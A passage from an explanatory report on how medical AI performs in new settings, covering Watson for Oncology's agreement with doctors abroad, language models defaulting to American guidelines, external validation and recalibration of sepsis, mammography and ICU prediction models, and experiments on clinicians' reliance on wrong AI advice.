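| Icotinib instead of gefitinib | Reasonable local choice | Studies found similar effects |
| S-1 without radiotherapy in Korea | Unclear, perhaps a reasonable choice | The study did not compare outcomes |
| No CDK4/6 inhibitor in China | Worse care because of access | Doctors couldn't prescribe the drug |
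| Chemotherapy without radiotherapy in Qingdao | Possibly worse local care | Limited equipment was one of the reasons |

The last row concerns 11 patients for whom the system had also recommended radiotherapy. Tian and colleagues attribute the low use of radiotherapy in China to limited equipment and technique, side effects, and cost. The patients' doctors may have been right to avoid a treatment they couldn't deliver well. But if the hospital could improve its radiotherapy, calling the disagreement a local preference would hide a reason to do so.

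Two questions help sort such cases. The first is whether the New York specialists would still give the advice after reading the patient's whole record. If not, the system has made an error or someone has left out a fact. The second is whether the local doctors would follow the advice if the treatment were available, free and well delivered. If so, the patient is missing out on better care. If the specialists would stand by the advice and the local doctors would still refuse it, they disagree on the medicine, and evidence on outcomes has to settle the question.

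Few studies asked doctors exactly why they disagreed with the system. The one that comes closest, described by Wu and colleagues, covered 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients. Clinicians attributed 48 percent of the disagreements to their own clinical judgment and 33 percent to the system departing from the American NCCN guideline. They attributed only 11 percent to treatments being unavailable in China and 8 percent to treatments missing from the system.

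Drug availability is therefore much less dominant here than in Liang and colleagues' count of studies. The 33 percent also counts against the idea that Watson for Oncology simply applied American guidelines abroad. Some of those cases may reflect Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences, and others may be errors. "Clinical judgment" is too vague to help, since it could mean a sound decision or an outdated habit.

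### Systems trained in well-resourced hospitals

Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the gap between rich and poor hospitals causes problems even within one country. Developers tend to train medical AI at leading academic hospitals because these have the best data and their names help sell the product. Records from highly skilled doctors may also make it easier to convince regulators and insurers. Yet much of the promised benefit is in hospitals without such doctors. Price calls the errors caused by this mismatch "contextual bias" and says they can occur even if the care in the training data was excellent and fair.

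A missing drug or machine is the easier problem, because a doctor who can't provide a treatment will ignore the recommendation. Price worries more about treatments that are available but work well only when experts provide them. A powerful chemotherapy combination may be the best choice at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where specialist nurses can spot a dangerous side effect and intervene. In a community hospital without such nurses, a milder treatment may be safer.

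Price's other example is a surgeon who is removing an inflamed gallbladder and finds signs of cancer. A surgeon with the right training and instruments can remove the cancer immediately, which gives the patient the best chance of survival. A less experienced surgeon may damage the liver or tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer, so it is often better to stop and refer the patient. The right decision therefore depends on the surgeon and the hospital as well as the diagnosis. An AI trained only on cases from expert surgeons would have no examples from which to learn when to stop and refer.

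The bias can also raise costs. If a system keeps recommending PET scans, a small hospital may eventually buy a scanner, whether or not its patients need one. The patients at leading hospitals may not represent even their own city. Price cites research in which New York's academic medical centers admitted white patients at about three times the rate of black patients in 2009, after controlling for insurance, age and gender. The same research did not find this pattern in Boston.

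Price acknowledged in 2019 that there were no actual instances of harm to cite yet, but the Chinese studies offer possible ones. Giving chemotherapy and radiotherapy together requires more hospital resources than giving them in sequence, so the Hunan doctors' caution may have reflected their resources as much as their patients' physique. More recently, a Harvard team led by Marinka Zitnik named contextual errors as a key reason medical AI fails in hospitals and clinics, according to Digital Watch's *Harvard researchers highlight contextual risks in medical AI systems*.

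### Whose standard should apply

Liu and colleagues hoped that Watson for Oncology would standardize lung cancer treatment across China, where the quality of care varies widely, and Yao and colleagues thought it could help less developed regions. The best argument for an outside standard is that a patient in a small hospital would get the treatment that a leading center recommends. However, both teams also wanted IBM to add Chinese drugs and practices, which amounted to asking for a national standard set by China's leading hospitals.

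Local standards can draw on trials in similar patients and take account of what the health system provides. The doctors in Copenhagen argued along these lines when they preferred Nordic studies to American ones. But local standards may also reflect old equipment or a tight budget. If a developer builds those limits into the software, a doctor may read "not recommended" as a medical judgment when it only means "not affordable". A patient who could pay for the drug or travel to another hospital might never hear of those options.

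Guidelines from any country also leave gaps. *Position* notes that they rarely cover what to do when a patient won't follow the usual treatment, and it recommends that developers focus more on patients' outcomes. That would help answer questions such as whether S-1 alone works as well as chemotherapy with radiotherapy, but it would not settle the statin case, where the two countries differ over how much benefit justifies treating someone.

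The most defensible approach is to separate evidence about what a treatment does from decisions about how much benefit is worth the cost. The evidence can come from any country with similar patients and quality of care, but the decisions belong to the country that pays for the drug and whose patients take it. A good system would show the medically preferred treatment even when patients cannot get it, explain why it is unavailable, and then give the best alternative.

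### Do language models default to American guidelines?

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven of Google's Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models on the 731 cases built from the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, with the region named in the prompt. The table shows the average share of answers that followed the relevant edition. The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

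| What the models received | US version | International version | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's case and the region | 69% | 58% | 11.1 |
| The same, with web search | 69% | 62% | 6.5 |
| The same, with the matching edition | 82% | 77% | 5.4 |

Naming the region was not enough to make the models follow local guidance. The study had no version that left the region out, so it can't show whether naming it helped at all. The models sometimes used local terms, such as Britain's NHS pathways or 999 emergency number, while still applying criteria more typical of the United States. These terms could mislead a British doctor into thinking the advice followed British guidance.

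Most of the Flash models nearly closed the gap when given the guideline edition for the matching region, but the smaller Flash Lite models did worse. Web search reduced the gap almost as much as the matching edition did, but the International score was still only 62 percent, so a small gap between countries is a poor sign of quality by itself. Models given the wrong region's edition scored well below those given no guideline at all.

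A model may assume which country a patient is in from the language of the question. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave a model equivalent descriptions of a patient in several languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30 percent of its English answers and none of its Japanese answers, although it rated the severity about the same in every language. Patients in Japan normally go to a clinic first, so the Japanese answers suited people living there, but they would not suit a Japanese speaker in the United States. An English speaker in Tokyo who followed the English advice might go to the emergency room when a clinic would be enough.

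A model's developer may also matter. When Tan and colleagues asked models to name the guideline behind a recommendation, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba for most regions, but not for mainland China. No model named the right guideline more than 60 percent of the time for any country, region or international body.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) discusses two further studies from 2025. Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not reliably give the colorectal cancer screening advice that applied in the patient's country. Nimo and colleagues found that medical language models defaulted to Western treatments in African settings where the local health system would prescribe something else. They note that about 80 percent of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care.

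The African result is less clearly an error. A proven drug may well be better than a herbal remedy, and a model that recommended the remedy just because it was customary could do harm. But a model that ignores herbal medicine may suggest a drug the patient can't get, or suggest one without checking for herbal remedies that interact with it.

### What localization repairs and what it leaves

Localization means adapting a system to local guidelines, drugs, patients and resources. The Hunan and Beijing studies both report that agreement would exceed 90 percent if the system accepted a few Chinese treatments, but the changes needed are quite different. In Beijing, adding two drugs would resolve 28 of the 44 disagreements. In Hunan, adding local drugs would resolve only 7 of 51, raising concordance from 65.8 to about 70 percent. Nearly all the remaining improvement there would come from accepting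 chemotherapy and radiotherapy given in sequence, which may or may not be as good for patients.

The researchers calculated both figures after seeing the disagreements, and nobody tested a localized version on new patients. Adding a hospital's usual treatments to the list raises agreement with that hospital even if those treatments are poor.

Systems that Chinese developers built on local knowledge show high agreement with clinicians. Wu and colleagues report 80.4 percent for a breast cancer system and 93.0 percent for a stomach cancer system, compared with 54.5 percent for Watson for Oncology in Qingdao. These studies covered different patients, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what localization adds.

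The usual way to make a language model follow local guidelines is to search a library of them and add the relevant text to the prompt. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Britain's NICE guidelines. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' larger set of 3,200 American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline in 83.1 percent of cases without help, 92.4 percent with the full text of the right guideline, and 96.2 percent with only the relevant section. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and when given one, the model sometimes applied a rule meant for a different group.

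The system also has to find the right guideline. When Gemini could choose up to five guidelines from a list of 354, it included the right one for 97 percent of the treatment questions but only 56 percent of the questions where the diagnosis was still open. Localizing advice this way is therefore more reliable once doctors know what the patient has.

Someone also has to keep the library up to date. In 2025, American guidelines lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which patients with mildly raised blood pressure should start medication, from 10 to 7.5 percent. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4 percent would get a prescription under the new rule but not under the old one. In tests on 630 such changes, supplying the current edition raised the models' average score by 15 percentage points, from 70.9 percent. Every model scored lower with the old edition than with no guideline.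 A hospital that loads its guidelines once and never updates them could therefore get worse advice than if it had loaded none.

Even a current local guideline would not have given Watson for Oncology the information that the Hunan patient had tuberculosis, or that a patient in Incheon wanted to join a trial. Nor would it address Price's main concern. A developer can easily mark a drug as unavailable in Beijing, but would need records of how a particular hospital's own patients fared to find out whether that hospital can safely give chemotherapy and radiotherapy together.

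## Tests of prediction models in new populations

Risk models can be checked against what later happens to the patient, which is a firmer reference standard than the tumor board's choice used to judge treatment recommenders. In external validation, researchers run a finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it, and compare its output with what later happened to them. But the result can change a great deal depending on how the researchers define an event such as sepsis.

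### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the patients it is used on. One form is a difference in patient characteristics, such as age. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries. All the centers applied the same entry criteria, yet the average patient age at the nine largest ranged from 43 to 56.

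Another form concerns how common the disease is. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of the patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity). Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital where 20% have the condition | Hospital where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
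| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but a doctor who learned to trust its alerts in the first would be wrong to trust five out of six of them in the second. In practice, sensitivity and specificity often differ between hospitals, as does the proportion of patients who are ill. In the ovarian study, 26 percent of tumors were malignant at specialist cancer centers and 10 percent elsewhere, and the models distinguished malignant from benign tumors somewhat better at the cancer centers.

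Finally, the relationship between findings and outcomes can differ in a new population. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because hospitals treated them more intensively. A model trained on those records would associate asthma with a lower risk of death. In a hospital that didn't give these patients extra care, it would underestimate the risk for some of the people in most danger.

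Medical records also reflect local habits of testing and treatment. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably already worried about the patient, so the order itself predicts illness before the result comes back. The order has no predictive value in a hospital that runs the same test on every patient at dawn. A model that has learned to use the timing of tests at one hospital will apply the same pattern at another, even if the testing routine there is different.

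### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A model can rank patients well but estimate their risk poorly. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Halving every risk estimate would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

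Van Calster and colleagues give an example of calibration worsening without a steady decline in discrimination. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over the course of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average estimate rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Surgeons could still use the score to judge which of two patients was in more danger, but anyone who used it to decide whether an operation was too risky would have turned away patients with good prospects.

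Differences between countries can be as large as differences over time. Researchers tested one model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but only about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. The researchers' figures imply that a new hospital could plausibly have anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted.

A model's AUROC can fall in a new population even if the model has learned nothing false, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk. The median AUROC of 104 cardiovascular disease models fell from 0.76 to 0.64 in new patients, and about a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike.

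### Sepsis models in Boston and Amsterdam

Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a neural network that estimates every hour whether an intensive care patient will go into septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. They trained versions on records from a Boston hospital, from an Amsterdam hospital and from both, and then measured the AUROC on patients they had held back:

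| Training data | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Each hospital got the best results from a version trained on its own patients. (The Boston figure of 0.83 comes from the study that introduced the model in 2019.) A version trained on both sets of patients worked better across the two hospitals, but somewhat less well at each than that hospital's own version. The paper's results show that the Boston version transferred better than the Amsterdam one, although its discussion states the reverse. Amsterdam had about a tenth as many patients with septic shock as Boston, so its version had fewer examples to learn from. Urea blood test results were also missing from 86.5 percent of the Amsterdam data, compared with 0.5 percent of the Boston data.

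False alarms were a serious problem in Amsterdam, where only 1.3 percent of the Boston version's alarms were correct, compared with 17 percent in Boston. The move doesn't explain most of this drop, since only 2.1 percent of the alarms from Amsterdam's own version were correct. The researchers' criteria marked 0.55 percent of the Amsterdam hours as positive, compared with 8.8 percent of the Boston hours. When a condition is that rare, nearly all alarms are false wherever the model comes from.

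The two versions' scores were also not comparable. The alarm threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms in Amsterdam was 0.43 for the Boston version and 0.0125 for the local one. In each test, the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients on whom they measured performance. A hospital that kept Boston's threshold of 0.27 would probably have had even more false alarms.

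A low Brier score is weak evidence that a model of a rare condition works well. The score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. If 8.8 percent of cases are positive, a program that gives everyone a risk of zero scores 0.088. In the study, the Amsterdam version could barely rank Boston patients by risk, yet it scored 0.087 there, slightly better than the Boston version's 0.094.

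These results are consistent with a larger, earlier study by Moor and colleagues (2023), which Tan, Froese and colleagues cite. It pooled 136,478 intensive care admissions from four databases in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The study's sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the sites whose data it was trained on and 0.76 at other sites. Adjusting the model with a tenth of the new site's data raised the latter figure to 0.81, recovering a little over half of the loss.

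Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues then also tested models that predict death and acute kidney injury, using 334,812 intensive care stays from Europe and the United States. The AUROC fell by up to 0.20 at new hospitals. Training on data from several hospitals reduced this drop, but techniques designed to make models more general added little.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a sepsis model occurred within the United States. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model sent alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About one in eight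 hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis.

When a University of Michigan team tested the Epic Sepsis Model, the AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A different mix of patients may explain part of the gap, but Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US public health authorities use and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan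 researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests of this first version, so the Michigan result was not unusual.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare them, the researchers found the score at each site that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

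| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one on the same patients. The old version ran silently at all four sites, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's performance still varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40 percent of its cases. The model was best at ranking patients by risk at MetroHealth, but its alerts were not the most reliable there because sepsis was rarest at that site. The researchers think that the model works better on infections that patients already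 have when they arrive than on those that begin in the hospital. At Emory, 72 percent of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan.

The table somewhat overstates the model's performance because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also doesn't show how the model performs in a hospital that skips the local adjustment. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

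### Mammograms and scanners

Imaging models may also transfer poorly, because scanners leave their own traces on images. Van Calster and colleagues mention a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients, scanned on similar machines with similar urgency, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently made little use of the bone itself and relied instead on signs of which patients doctors were worried about.

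Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of the mammography device in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran a commercial cancer-detection program on 22,673 screening mammograms from a single Swiss canton, taken on Siemens, Philips and GE devices. The program scores each mammogram up to 100, and images from the Philips device averaged about ten points lower than the rest, even after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. An executive at the program's maker said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices.

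With a single threshold of 23 for all three machines, the program flagged 90 percent of the cancers imaged on the Siemens and GE machines but only 66 percent of those on the Philips machine. Separate thresholds (37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips) raised the Philips figure to 77 percent and cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent. The Philips gain was four more cancers out of 35, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure it, so the gain may be smaller in new patients. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the program even with their own threshold.

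Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) report much larger losses in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. They trained five models on American mammograms and tested them on Chinese, Indian and British ones, where the AUROC dropped by between 0.165 and 0.320. The study can't separate the effect of the population from that of the imaging equipment, because the American training images were digitized film and the Chinese ones came from digital detectors. The British set also had only 322 images.

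Gabbualoy and colleagues also cite a review of 89 radiology studies in which the median drop in performance was only about 0.03. They describe an Australian test in which an American mammography model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.76, then recovered to 0.84 after training on local images. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model will perform much worse on its patients, although large losses are possible.

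### A model that transferred well

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, built models that used the first 48 hours of measurements to predict which intensive care patients would die in the hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital and tested them, without adjustment, on 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals. One version used only each patient's latest values, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A second added how those values had changed over the 48 hours. A third also included when and how often staff had taken the measurements.

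The version with trends had an AUROC of 0.82 at the new hospitals, versus 0.79 for the latest values alone, and its risk estimates were close to the observed rates. Trends improved predictions at 91 percent of the 79 hospitals with enough patients to judge. Information on timing and frequency improved predictions for later patients in Boston but had no clear benefit elsewhere, and predictions were slightly worse with it when Pike weighted all hospitals equally.

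Several things probably made the transfer easier. Death doesn't depend on a disputed definition, and it was about equally common in the two groups, at 12.9 and 12.3 percent. Falling blood pressure means much the same in any hospital, while the interval between readings depends on local routine. Pike also matched variables and units by hand and dropped variables, including ventilation, that the hospitals recorded in ways he couldn't reconcile. But Futoma and colleagues point out that many intensive care deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, and hospitals may differ in how they make that decision. A similar test across national borders would be harder.

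The timing of measurements did improve predictions in Boston when Pike reversed the experiment and trained on the many hospitals, even with the training group cut to 7,762 patients. A model trained on many hospitals' routines can apparently learn which patterns hold across them.

The model with trends was worse calibrated for later patients in Boston (2013 onward) than for patients at the 204 other hospitals.

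### Can a model ever be "validated"?

Researchers broadly agree that one successful external test is not enough to approve a prediction model for clinical use, but they disagree about what the standard should be instead. Hospitals and journals often treat such a test as approval anyway. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

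Futoma and colleagues argue that trying to build prediction models that work everywhere often produces mediocre ones. They imagine a large hospital whose model predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because the large hospital has a policy restricting antibiotics and the rural one doesn't. They see no reason for the large hospital to stop using it. In their view, local habits are useful information, and removing them to make a model more general reduces its accuracy. They make exceptions for some imaging, such as detecting eye disease in diabetics, and for research into the biology of disease.

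Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the word "validated" but draw a different lesson. Patients, measurements and practice vary between places and change over time, so even good results in dozens of places can't guarantee good results in the next. They want more external validation, in many places at once, to measure *how much* performance varies. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, take the position furthest from this. They would have every hospital test the model on its own patients before use and at intervals afterward, and would stop treating external validation as the standard.

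The disagreement is about whether results from other hospitals help predict how a model will perform at a new one. Local testing measures this directly, but only after the hospital has chosen a model and collected data. Before that, results from many hospitals are the best guide available. They can reveal patterns, such as the finding in Pike's study that trends in vital signs transfer more reliably than the timing of measurements. They can also show how widely results vary, as they did for the COVID-19 model. Futoma and colleagues acknowledge that their local model may fail even at the first hospital if that hospital drops its antibiotic policy. A hospital has good reason to want both kinds of evidence, and the local evidence should decide whether it uses the model.

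### Recalibration, local thresholds and silent trials

Recalibration corrects a model's risk estimates without rebuilding the model. The standard method works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing *a* raises or lowers everyone's estimated risk, and changing *b* spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. If only the frequency of the disease differs, adjusting *a* is enough. In the worked example, a patient with an alert in the first hospital has odds of 180 to 80, or 2.25, of having the condition. The odds before any test are 12.25 times lower in the second hospital (20 to 980 instead of 200 to 800). Dividing 2.25 by 12.25 gives a patient with an alert there odds of about 0.18, or a risk of 16 percent, as in the table.

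The COVID-19 model also needed *b*, because its estimates were too extreme. On average, the best correction was to halve its log-odds. But as long as *b* is positive, neither number changes the order of the patients, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks them badly, such as the Amsterdam sepsis model in Boston. Improving the ranking takes retraining on local patients, which needs far more data. Moor and colleagues used a tenth of the local records, which would average about 3,400 intensive care admissions per database.

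A hospital can also keep the scores and change the threshold at which the model raises an alert. This is simple, and the Epic and Swiss results show how much it can matter, but it has to be repeated. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening program where the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3 percent of women for further tests. Local calibration cut this to 13.0 percent, but a later software upgrade on the mammography equipment roughly tripled the rate.

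In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Youssef and colleagues suggest testing the model on the hospital's past records, then running a silent trial, and then adjusting the model with data from that trial. The silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in past records, such as a test result that reaches the database hours after the model has to make its prediction. It also gives the cleanest comparison between predictions and outcomes, because when doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts or whether the alerts will fit into their work.

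These tests need enough patients who develop the condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, a test would need 5,000 to 10,000 patients. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would take 20 months to more than three years to collect them, and its patients, equipment or software might change in the meantime. The Swiss study found only 130 cancers in almost 23,000 mammograms. Just 35 of them were on the Philips device, so the true detection rate there could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, even with the device's own threshold.

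Small hospitals could therefore pool their results with hospitals that have similar patients and the same equipment, or start with a threshold from such a hospital and adjust only the overall level of risk, which takes fewer cases than retraining. Futoma and colleagues expect models to transfer best between neighboring hospitals with similar practices. Small hospitals could also train a simple model on their own data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) reports that simple models trained only on local intensive care data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

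Developers can also design a model to abstain. COMPOSER, a sepsis model described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, labels a patient "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. A hospital can use this check without first collecting outcomes. The check can catch unusual patients or missing tests, but it could easily miss a change in how ordinary-looking findings relate to outcomes, as in the asthma example.

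## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong advice

A system that transfers badly harms patients only if the clinicians who use it fail to notice its mistakes. Researchers study how often this happens by giving clinicians written cases or scans with advice, some of it wrong, and comparing the clinicians' answers with a reference answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. For example, a doctor may stop looking for sepsis because a model has raised no alert. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of software that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases.

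Following a machine is often the right thing to do, so experiments need to separate good reliance from bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes, all in cases where the user's first decision and the advice differ:

| First decision | Advice | User switches | User doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

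If the first decision and the advice are the same, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the user relied on the AI.

These labels depend on who turned out to be right, which the doctor doesn't know at the time. A doctor may have good reason to trust a system that has proved more accurate than doctors on similar local patients, and will still sometimes accept wrong advice from it. That counts as over-reliance in the table, but it isn't careless. Trust in a system that nobody has tested on local patients is harder to justify, even when the advice happens to be right.

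### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose each case has one correct answer, and a clinician who sees the advice either keeps the first answer or switches to the system's. Then:

change in accuracy = (rate of switching to right advice × share of cases where only the system is right) − (rate of switching to wrong advice × share of cases where only the clinician is right)

In a hypothetical example, clinicians are right in 80 percent of cases and switch to the system's answer in 60 percent of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong. The system is right in 90 percent of cases, and its errors are independent of theirs. The system is right and the clinician wrong in 18 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), while the clinician is right and the system wrong in 8 percent (0.8 × 0.1). Switching therefore raises the clinicians' accuracy by 0.6 × 18 − 0.6 × 8, or 6 percentage points.

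| System right | Only the system right | Only the clinician right | Change in clinicians' accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 19.4% | 2.4% | +10.2 |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | +6 |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | −6 |

A system that is right 90 percent of the time where it was built and 70 percent of the time abroad would therefore improve clinicians' decisions at home and worsen them abroad, even though both groups treat its advice the same way.

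When the two switching rates are equal, the change in accuracy is that rate multiplied by the difference between the system's accuracy and the clinicians'. Clinicians can benefit from a system less accurate than they are only if they switch to right advice more readily than to wrong advice. With the 70 percent system, they break even if they switch to right advice 60 percent of the time and to wrong advice 35 percent of the time.

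Under-reliance matters more as systems improve. In the table's top row, clinicians would gain 17 points instead of 10 if they always followed the 97 percent system.

### Language models and real mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both switching rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who first answered alone. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches European guidelines and a textbook, together with the passages it cited. They could then change their own answer. The wrong answers were the model's own, since the researchers planted no errors.

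The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. CORA was right and the physicians were initially wrong on 171 of the 736 answers, and the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these (64 percent). The reverse was true of 48 answers, and the physicians gave up their own right answer in 17 of these (35 percent). By the formula, accuracy should have risen by 12.6 points. It rose by 11.8 because the physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

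These physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. If clinicians who were right 80 percent of the time had the same two switching rates, even the 70 percent system would leave their accuracy almost unchanged. But the switching rate for wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between about 22 and 49 percent. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering alone.

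The results are worse in experiments with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

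Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9 percent in the group given unchanged recommendations and 73.3 percent in the group given some altered ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. If the errors didn't lower scores in the second group's three unaltered cases, the adjusted loss in its altered cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

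The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between physicians who got good advice and physicians who got partly bad advice. Some of that difference is help that the second group didn't get. A hospital deciding whether to install such a system would want to know how far the physicians fell below their unaided level, which could be much less than 14 points.

### Doctors who adapt the advice

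Clinicians don't always choose between their own plan and an AI's. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. On past records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions, but not in complex cases. The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, after a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible plan.

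Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal plan in 47.1 percent of decisions. Those who saw the model's single recommended treatment did so in 56.3 percent, although always following the recommendation would have given an optimal plan in only 31.8 percent. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the poor advice made decisions worse.

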